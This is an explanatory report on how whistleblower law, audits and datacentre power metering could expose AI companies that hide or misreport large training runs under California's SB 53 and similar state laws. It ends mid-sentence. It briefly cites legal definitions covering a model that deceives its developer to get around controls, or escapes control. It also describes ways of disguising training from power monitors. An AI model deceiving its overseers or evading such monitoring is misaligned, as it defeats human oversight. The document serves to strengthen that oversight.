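# Whistleblower Protections and Rewards for Enforcing AI Training-Run Reporting

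## What AI developers must report about training, and who checks it

Whistleblower protections and rewards for AI training-run reporting are legal rules that encourage employees, contractors and other insiders to tell the government when an AI company hides or misreports how it trains its models. Protections forbid the employer to punish the whistleblower, and rewards give the whistleblower a share of the money that the government collects because of the tip. American law has long used both, for example against contractors who cheat the government. California has protected some employees of AI companies only since January 2026, and a federal bill with a wider reach, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AI WPA), has been before Congress since May 2025. No program yet pays rewards specifically for tips about AI training.

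A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes it. Some lawmakers want companies to report large runs to a public authority, because a large run is an early sign that a powerful model is coming. The authority then mostly has to rely on the company's own account of what it ran. Insiders know more, but what they can do with that knowledge depends on what the law requires companies to report. As of December 2026, American law requires less reporting than one might expect.

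### Measuring a training run

Lawmakers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a legal duty applies, usually 10^26 in American law.

A cluster of 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, performs 2 × 10^19 operations a second in total. At that rate, it would take 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Twice as many chips would take 29 days. The speed assumed for each chip is around 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip from 2022. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their sustained speed and the length of a run can calculate its total operations by hand.

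Deciding what to count is harder. California's law includes the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) and other material modifications. Suppose the cluster above spends 40 days on a first run, about 7 × 10^25 operations, and another 23 days on reinforcement learning, about 4 × 10^25. Neither stage exceeds the threshold by itself, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. The definition does not mention failed experiments or the computation spent on generating training data with another model, so a developer could be honestly unsure of its total or could deliberately undercount it.

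A compute threshold is also only a rough guide to danger, because two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), warns that an overly broad threshold puts needless rules on fairly harmless models. The threshold is practical, though, because a company can estimate its compute before training starts and know in advance whether the law applies.

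### The federal duty that came and went

President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 created the first American requirement to report training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies that were developing or planned to develop models using more than 10^26 training operations had to report their current and planned training to the federal government. They also had to report who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

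In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. Each quarter, companies would have told the department about any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months, then answered its questions. Under such a rule, omitting such a run from a quarterly report would be a clear violation, and an employee who had seen the cluster's schedule could show the omission.

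The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no federal duty to report training runs has replaced it. Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Congress had stalled on AI regulation while the states went ahead.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains five reporting and disclosure duties:

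1. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must review it every year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.
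2. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and of the part that outside evaluators played.
3. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.
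4. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
5. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

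A transparency report does not have to state how much compute was used. A company can therefore release a model in full compliance with the second duty without ever disclosing how many operations were used to train it.

### Whether a hidden run breaks SB 53

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and tells nobody outside the company. The run takes about 116 days on the cluster described above, which is longer than one quarterly reporting period.

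The run does not by itself violate SB 53. Starting it makes the company a frontier developer, if it was not one already, because the definition includes a person who has "initiated the training" of a model and intends to exceed the compute threshold. But the Act does not require frontier developers to announce their runs. A transparency report is due only on deployment, which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving the model to an outside tester mainly for evaluation does not count, and a model that stays inside the company never requires a transparency report. The quarterly summaries cover assessments of internal use, and a half-trained model may not have been used internally or assessed. Incidents must be reported, and one could happen during training, since the definition includes a model that deceives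 its developer to get around the developer's controls, where this materially raises catastrophic risk. But most runs will presumably not produce an incident.

A company that hides a training run can still break the law in doing so. Suppose its framework promises a risk assessment before any model grows past a certain size, and the company skips the assessment to keep the run quiet. It has then failed to comply with its own framework, which SB 53 penalizes. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends this style of regulation, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. That is a fair reason to let companies write their own commitments, but the company's wording then determines what an insider can report as a breach, and a vague framework is hard to violate.

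A company that publicly denied having a model it knew to be dangerous would probably violate SB 53, because the denial concerns catastrophic risk. The case would be much weaker if the company only understated the number of operations in a training run, because SB 53 has no general ban on false statements about compute.

Companies below the revenue threshold must still provide transparency and incident reports, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Revenue is also an odd measure of size, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few customers falls below the threshold whatever it trains.

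### Who checks

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, allows only the state's Attorney General to sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports and must review those about incidents.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the design as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, then empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The statute is weaker on verification, since it creates no inspections and requires no outside audit. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot compare them with other information. The Attorney General has general powers to investigate breaches of state law, but still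 needs some reason to suspect a particular company. Employee tips are the obvious source of such grounds, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report a violation or a grave danger to the public.

California's legislature seems to have recognized that a count of operations inside a private data center is hard for outsiders to verify. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the Act's definitions, and it must aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

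### New York and Illinois

Two more states have passed similar laws, but neither is in force yet. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Unlike the other two laws, it requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three states use the 10^26 and $500 million revenue thresholds.

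| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028) |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Statement identifying the developer | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Notice of each training run | No | No | No |

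The identifying statement is the requirement closest to training-run reporting. Under both the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

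New York's law covers hidden runs in the state because it applies to companies that "develop" a model. If a company with enough revenue secretly trained its first model above the threshold in a New York data center in 2027 without a statement on file, the training itself would break the law. A company that had already filed could start its second or tenth run in the same building without reporting it to the state, because nothing in its statement would have changed. If the run takes place in another state, New York's law does not apply to the model until the company deploys or operates it in New York.

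The Illinois audit could do somewhat more. From 2028, the auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary to judge whether the company complies with its framework and its publication duties. The auditor might find an undisclosed run this way, but the law does not require a list of runs or a count of operations.

New York is the most likely place for a real reporting duty to emerge. Its law sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might use this power to require notice of large training runs, though developers could well object that the legislature never chose such a duty. Until the office adopts such a rule, insiders have nothing to enforce under this power.

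The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). That standard centers on published safety frameworks, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies also says regulators are converging on (*Toward a Federal Framework*). The standard may not last, because the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

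### Voluntary federal commitments

The federal government has adopted only voluntary measures since 2025. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Because access is tied to an upcoming release, the framework would not reveal training runs for models that a company keeps for its own use.

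In September 2026 six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the Accord provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the agreement as "police yourselves". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. Until it does, a company that breaks them usually breaks no law. An employee who exposes the breach may embarrass the company, but gives prosecutors no grounds to act unless the company has also deceived someone the law protects, such as its investors.

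A true notification duty is not hard to write, and Article 52 of the EU's AI Act contains one. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. An employee there who knows that a model is over that line and that the company sent no notice has, in most cases, a violation to report. California has no such duty, so an employee there with the same knowledge needs something more to report, such as a skipped assessment or a misleading public statement about risk.

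## What insiders can see that audits miss

A company that must notify the authorities of a large model, as Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires, can still mislead them. It might leave out a training run. It might also declare the run but understate the number of operations, credit the work to another entity such as a contractor or sister company, or give a false date or purpose. An auditor with the company's documents, an analyst using public information and an employee who was there would each have a different chance of noticing.

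| What is false | Auditor with the company's documents | Outside analyst | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run is missing | Finds it if a document mentions it or if chip time is unaccounted for | Knows roughly how much computing power the company has, seldom what it is doing | Worked on the run, or watched it fill the cluster |
| Operations understated | Can redo the sum, if the logs are complete | Has an estimate that may be several times too high or too low | Knows which stages the company left out of the total |
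| Run credited to another entity | Has contracts and invoices, which may support the false version | Often cannot tell whose work a rented cluster is doing | Knows who gave the instructions and who received the finished model |
| False date or purpose | Can compare the report with dated orders and logs | May notice a release that came too soon after the declared start | Has the planning documents and the messages from launch day |

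Auditors can ask for every invoice and log and add them up, while most employees know only a few projects. But the company supplies the documents, and an auditor can hardly ask about a run that none of them mention.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a log that would make a company's compute use easier to add up. The company would record every use of its chips, in chip-hours. The entry for a research job would list its owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets, and link to any further jobs it started. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. No law requires such a log. Dean and Larsen think the basic scheme is too weak against a company that tries hard to get around it, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. They still worry about lying executives and about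 conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

If a developer has a million chips of the speed assumed earlier, a six percent margin covers 60,000 of them, enough to complete 10^26 operations in about 48 days. An audit that accurate would catch a company that secretly gave half its chips to a new model, but it could still miss a run above the legal threshold.

### Who holds the evidence

A run of that size uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so people in several jobs, who hold different evidence, are likely to notice it.

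- Training engineers know the model's size and how much text went into it. Those two numbers are enough for a fair estimate, because training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (a weight that the model uses on a given input) for each token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Engineers also know about later stages, such as reinforcement learning, that belong in the total.
- Cluster operators have the scheduler's records, which give the number of chips in each job and when it started and stopped. They may not know what the job produced.
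- Finance staff have the bills for rented chips and electricity, and know which legal entity paid them. This matters most when a company credits a run to somebody else.
- Staff at a cloud provider can tell how many chips a customer reserved and how hard the chips worked, though usually not what the customer computed.
- Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, have used the model itself. They can say that it exists, when they received it and how capable it is, but seldom how many operations it took.
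- Lawyers and compliance staff know what the company told the government.

A violation is a mismatch between a training run and the company's report, and few of these insiders know about both. A cluster operator who sees 50,000 chips busy for two months will probably assume that the legal department filed the report. A compliance officer may sign a false report in good faith because they never heard about a run on a rented cluster. As a result, far more people could prove that a large run took place than know that the company failed to report it. A reporting law could narrow this gap with little added burden by requiring companies to show their reports to technical staff, who would then notice what was missing.

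### How far off an outside estimate can be

Outsiders try to estimate how much computation goes into well-known models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for the company's Claude models have typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported from the same article that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these set performance records. Those figures put most of the year's Claude models below the threshold at which the American laws apply, so an analyst who had placed them above it was wrong on the point a regulator would care about most.

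A reply by Vladimir_Nesov to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates how this happens. Nesov had guessed that training one family of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations, based partly on Anthropic's prices and probable profit margin, which hint at the models' size. The guess assumed about 650 billion active parameters, 120 tokens of training text for each, and six operations per parameter for each token. A training engineer would know the first two numbers, but Nesov had to estimate them, and after Kaplan's article he suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which comes to about 7 × 10^25 operations. Neither change looks dramatic, but together they cut the total to about a quarter and move it below the threshold.

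Nesov also had to guess the number format. A chip such as the H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. SB 53 sets its threshold in operations without naming a format, so a company and an analyst could honestly report totals for the same training run that differ by a factor of two.

Another common method starts from electricity. *my picture of the present in ai*, also on LessWrong, includes an estimate for Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. It assumes 300 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 H100s, which could perform 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second at full speed. Three months at 40 percent of full speed gives 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If the true figure were 20 percent, the total would halve, but the original estimate is 13 times the threshold, so even quite large errors would leave it above the line. Outside estimates are useful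 for identifying giant runs but poor at judging whether a mid-sized run crossed the threshold.

They are also poor at identifying whose run it was. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks computing power, separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs and others get an allocation from a parent company. Anthropic, for example, rents some of its capacity from Google. An analyst who knows that a building is busy may well not know which tenant is using it.

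Corrections to the estimates usually come from developers. Willison (2025) recorded an earlier case in which Anthropic told a writer, after publication, that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 model. The corrections may well be accurate, but they are companies' statements about their own training, which a regulator would want to check independently.

### What a power meter adds

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how to check compliance with arms-control-style agreements on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months, without relying on the developer's word. An inspector must confirm both that declared computation was what the developer said it was and that no undeclared computation took place. The paper describes six "layers" of checking that could each do this largely independently. Three are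 technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could help with both tasks and call them simple, precedented and ready to implement. They expect that people will be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done. They caution that the effect of whistleblower programs depends on how many people are in on the violation and how loyal they are. They were also writing about a harder setting, in which the government itself may be running the hidden project and looking for the informant. An employee reporting a private company to an American regulator should be safer, though how much safer depends on the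 law.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests how well power metering, one of the technical checks, might work from outside the building. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Their power use rises and falls in step, which produces a narrow peak in the frequency spectrum of the building's electricity demand. Answering users' requests (inference) produces no such regular pattern. The frequency drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the paper follows it with a type of tracking algorithm also used in sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

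When the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases where the building was only serving users. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of disguise. The strongest hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale experiments, a model trained with the disguise also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same quality. If that held at full size, a 58-day run would take 112 to 213 days on the same cluster, leaving more time for people to notice it.

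These figures all come from simulated power data, and data from a real building may be messier. The method also responds to any load with a similar rhythm, whether or not it is AI training. A meter on one building cannot identify the model, the company behind the run or its purpose, and it cannot detect training at a data center that nobody knew to monitor. An insider's tip can supply much of this missing information. For example, a cluster operator can name the building, and a meter can then confirm that something like training is happening there. The run's duration, taken from the meter's records, can be combined with a chip count from the operator or purchase records to give a rough limit on the number of operations.

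### The chance that somebody reports

An agency can count on tips more when more people know about a violation. Suppose n people know a company has misreported a run, and each independently reports it with probability p. The chance that all stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 200 people know of a reporting violation and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63 percent. If only 20 people know, it falls to 10 percent, and each would need a 4.9 percent chance of reporting to bring it back to 63 percent. Nobody has measured how likely AI company employees are to report, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off. Legal protections and rewards mainly affect how likely each person is to report, while the company has considerable control over how many people know.

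Real employees do not decide independently, and this usually lowers the chance that anyone reports. Colleagues hear the same explanation from the same lawyer, hold shares in the same company and watch what happens to the first person who complains. Suppose there is an even chance that the staff accept management's explanation and nobody reports, and that otherwise each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting. The average p is still 0.5 percent, but with 200 people the chance of at least one report drops from 63 to 43 percent. Each person may also assume that one of the other 199 will report. One person who speaks up may encourage others, but by then the agency already has its first tip.

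Management can also choose who knows about a run. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep teams apart, such as protecting trade secrets, and the same separation is enough to hide a run. An engineer who prepares data may never learn which model it was for. A manager who wanted secrecy would presumably pick loyal people, so both n and p would be lower than in the company at large.

Automation may further reduce the number of insiders who know about a given run. AI-driven work made up about 12 percent of the compute that Anthropic spent on AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure does not show that 12 percent of the staff have become unnecessary, but if AI agents launch and supervise more of the jobs, fewer engineers will have watched any particular run.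 Automated work can leave good records, and the log that Dean and Larsen propose would name the agent that started a job, but those records help only if somebody reads them and cares about what they show.

Companies could also add witnesses by hosting outside evaluators. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several independent organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. These evaluators would know a lot and would depend less on Anthropic for their careers than employees do. The plan is voluntary, and Anthropic can presumably end it.

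### How often employees uncover corporate fraud

Nobody has a record of hidden training runs, so the best available evidence comes from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Employees accounted for 17 percent, industry regulators and the media for 13 percent each, auditors for 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, for 7 percent.

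The figure for employees is probably too low, because Dyck and colleagues credited a journalist whenever an article named no source, and an unnamed employee may have been behind some of those stories. But the study covers only frauds that came out, so if employees are good at exposing some frauds and unable to expose others, it leaves out the second group.

Money seems to have made a difference. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and a whistleblower can more often claim a share of what it recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for other features of the industries. They found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which came without a reward, had any effect, though their data end only two years later. In 45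 percent of the employee cases the whistleblower stayed unnamed, and 82 percent of those who were named said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

Auditors' share of the cases rose from 6 to 24 percent after a new auditing standard in October 2002 gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. The number of cases is small, and the Enron and WorldCom scandals had put everyone on alert. Even so, the rise is a reason to take the yearly audits in the Illinois law seriously, since an auditor whose job includes looking for hidden training runs may find more than an auditor who only checks paperwork.

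Tips have a larger lead in more recent figures. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 fraud cases that its members investigated in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, internal audits 15 percent and external audits no more than 3 percent, although 83 percent of the organizations had external audits of their accounts. Employees sent 55 percent of the tips, so their tips exposed about 24 percent of all the cases. Vendors sent another 11 percent of the tips, which is encouraging for the prospect of tips from cloud providers.

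The comparison with AI is loose because most of these frauds were thefts from the employer, which wanted to uncover them and often ran a hotline to do so. A hidden training run benefits the employer, so the companies in the study by Dyck and colleagues are a closer match. The data are also limited because ACFE's members chose which cases to submit.

ACFE's figures on timing are less encouraging. The typical fraud went on for 12 months before anyone detected it, and those exposed by tips were found no sooner. The 116-day run described earlier would have finished long before then. A late tip can still lead to a penalty and alert the government to the model, but an agency hoping to step in during training would need tips much sooner than fraud investigators usually get them.

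### Checking a tip

Honest tips are often mistaken. An employee may not know that the company or an affiliate reported the run. A manager may have cancelled a run that an engineer saw on a schedule. Someone who sees a full cluster may mistake a hundred small experiments for one large model. Resentful employees may exaggerate, and rewards could tempt some people to send in guesses. Dyck and colleagues, in a 2010 summary of their study, considered this last worry manageable because experience in health care suggested that rewards need not bring too many frivolous suits. An agency for training runs would presumably also get far fewer tips than the SEC, which sorts through thousands a year, because only a handful of companies train models on this scale.

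The agency can do the first check without contacting the company. Suppose a tipster describes 8,000 chips running for 30 days. At the same assumed speed per chip as before, the run would total about 8 × 10^24 operations, a twelfth of the American threshold, and would not have to be reported unless it continued elsewhere. If the total is close to the threshold, the agency needs to know which details, especially the chip count and dates, the tipster saw directly and which the tipster worked out or heard from others. It can then compare the account with the reports on file, including those of affiliates and contractors.

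The agency could next ask outsiders with their own records, such as the cloud provider or the electricity company. Asking the developer is the quickest way to settle the matter but the most dangerous for the tipster. If 20 people know about a run, a precise question about it can give the source away. Requesting the scheduler's records of every large job over six months would reveal less about the source but give the agency more to read. An agency would need legal power to demand such records, which in California could come only from the Attorney General's general powers.

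Where a data center has a power meter, its readings can reveal much of the hidden training. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 day-long readings from data centers that claim to be only serving users cover hidden training. At the rates Kimpson and colleagues found for the strongest disguise, the method would flag 87 of those 100. It would also flag about 100 of the other 99,900, so about 47 percent of the flagged readings would cover hidden training.

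Suppose a credible tip is ten times as likely to come from a site with a hidden run as from one without. The tip alone raises the probability of a hidden run there from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred, which would hardly justify a raid. If the meter at that site has also raised an alarm, the probability reaches about 90 percent. The factor of ten is invented, but a tip and an alarm that are each weak evidence alone can be strong together as long as their errors have different causes.

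Two pieces of evidence will sometimes not be enough to show that a training run went unreported. A large physics simulation might have a rhythm like a training run's and also look like a secret model to a cluster operator in the next room. Both pieces of evidence would then have the same innocent cause, and the agency would need a third from someone who knew what the job was for, such as the engineer who launched it.

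## Who may report what, and to whom: SB 53 and the federal bills

Before sending a tip to an agency, an insider will want to know whether the employer can punish them for it. A whistleblower law defines which disclosures are protected by specifying who may make them, what they must be about and who must receive them. A worker whose tip fails any part of the definition has no claim under that law, even if the tip is true.

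California law protects almost any employee who reports a broken law to the government, but a company that keeps quiet about a training run usually breaks no law. Only safety staff are also protected when they report a danger that involves no violation, and the danger must be enormous. Three federal proposals would protect people who report smaller dangers, and two of them would also cover contractors. None had become law by early December 2026.

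### Covered employees under SB 53

SB 53 added a short whistleblower chapter to California's Labor Code, beginning at section 1107. The California Legislature defined a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In this chapter, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death, injury or property loss
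- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, where this materially raises catastrophic risk

People who test models for dangerous abilities clearly qualify for SB 53's protections, but it is much less clear who else does. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, notes that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights counts as an incident. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI leans toward the broad reading but expects that a court may have to decide.

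Under either reading, the people who know most about the size of a run mostly aren't covered. A training engineer can calculate the operations and a finance manager has the bills, but neither is responsible for the risk of incidents. A cluster operator who controls access to the weights could argue that the broad reading covers them, though few people would want to risk their career on that argument. Contractors have a weaker claim because the chapter protects only employees, but LawAI thinks a court might treat a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee.

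The employer must also be a frontier developer. In late January 2026 LawAI counted only two that were publicly known, OpenAI and xAI. This requirement can leave someone who reports a company's first large run unprotected. Suppose a safety evaluator estimates that the run will reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations and reports it to the state, but the company always meant to stop at 9 × 10^25. The company was never a frontier developer, so the evaluator was never a covered employee. SB 53 excuses reasonable mistakes about the danger or the violation, but not about whether the employer is a frontier developer. Since SB 53 also leaves the number format open, even a careful evaluator could make that mistake.

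### What covered employees may report

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's own rules, such as a skipped transparency report or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. They may also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. In both cases, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows such a violation or danger.

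The second category was new to California, and it is limited by the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. According to LawAI, the definition leaves out a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate events at different times, and a model that carries out a huge cyberattack because a person told it to. The definition also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

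In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin (2025) argues that whistleblowers would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, and that a good-faith belief would not be enough. That slightly overstates the burden, because an employee needs reasonable grounds for believing in the danger, not proof. But those grounds still have to support a forecast of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which most engineers could not responsibly make.

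SB 53's reporting duties concern frontier models, but its whistleblower chapter is broader and covers dangers from any "foundation model" that a frontier developer builds. An evaluator at a company that has already crossed the threshold can therefore report a dangerous model without first establishing how many operations were used to train it, which helps if the company has undercounted them.

SB 53's danger test protects people who report what a model can do much better than people who report only that it exists. An evaluator who has seen a model give expert help with a biological weapon has good grounds for a report, but one who knows only that 50,000 chips have been running for two months has almost none. Partly trained models often have no test results to support a report.

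### Where the report may go

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the general public, even when the danger is urgent.

Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the United States'. The rest of the Act points fairly clearly to California's. It orders the Attorney General to send the state legislature a yearly report on these disclosures, which California could hardly require of a federal official, and it lets covered employees use a hotline that the state Attorney General runs. The federal Attorney General would presumably count as a federal authority anyway. The bigger problem is that the Act doesn't define "federal authority".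 Both Luskin and LawAI doubt that the term includes a member of Congress, so an employee who briefed a senator might not be protected.

LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal agency has established authority over such risks. A report of such a danger might therefore be fully protected and still lead to no action.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. Someone who used the channel on the first day of the 116-day run described earlier would receive three updates before the run ended,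 and the board would hear about the report at least once. That could be enough to stop the run if the board did not know what the engineers were doing, but if the board had approved the secrecy, management would mostly just learn that somebody objects.

An employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief, but SB 53 forbids retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause, which is a stricter standard. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. The Act doesn't explicitly bar the company from trying to identify who sent a report. If the company opens the channel only to covered employees, and only 20 of them know about the run, it could soon work out who reported.

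Reports to the state are better shielded from outsiders because they are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list does not include the employee's confidentiality, though the rules for the Attorney General's yearly reports do. Those reports must give anonymized, aggregated information about the disclosures the office has reviewed.

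Those reports begin on January 1, 2027, and should provide the first public evidence of whether anyone uses the law. They will cover only disclosures from covered employees, so a tip from a cluster engineer would not have to appear in them.

### What section 1102.5 adds

California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, long predates SB 53 and may matter more for hidden training runs. It applies in every industry and forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. Employees may report to any government agency or the police, to a superior, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the violation.

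Commentators disagree about how SB 53 fits with section 1102.5. SB 53 provides that it does not limit that section. Luskin finds this clause unclear. She reads it as close to an admission that SB 53 leaves out many AI workers, and thinks it could mean only that they may raise concerns without the rights SB 53 grants. LawAI reads it as confirming that every employee may report a violation of SB 53.

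The text supports LawAI's reading. The clause refers to "the rights of employees who are not covered employees to report violations" of the whistleblower chapter or of SB 53's reporting rules. The legislature evidently assumed that those employees already had such rights, which come from section 1102.5. Luskin is correct that SB 53's remedies are for covered employees, but other employees can rely on the older law's remedies.

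A training engineer who knows that the company skipped a risk assessment promised in its published framework can safely report it, because failing to follow the framework violates SB 53. The engineer may also report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which is a government agency, although SB 53's own list of recipients does not include it. An employee of a smaller frontier developer that failed to publish a transparency report can do the same, because the omission violates the law even though SB 53 sets no penalty for that company.

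Section 1102.5 leaves two gaps. It protects employees but not contractors, and it does not protect reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53 partly fills the second gap, for covered employees and catastrophic risks only. Put together, the coverage looks like this:

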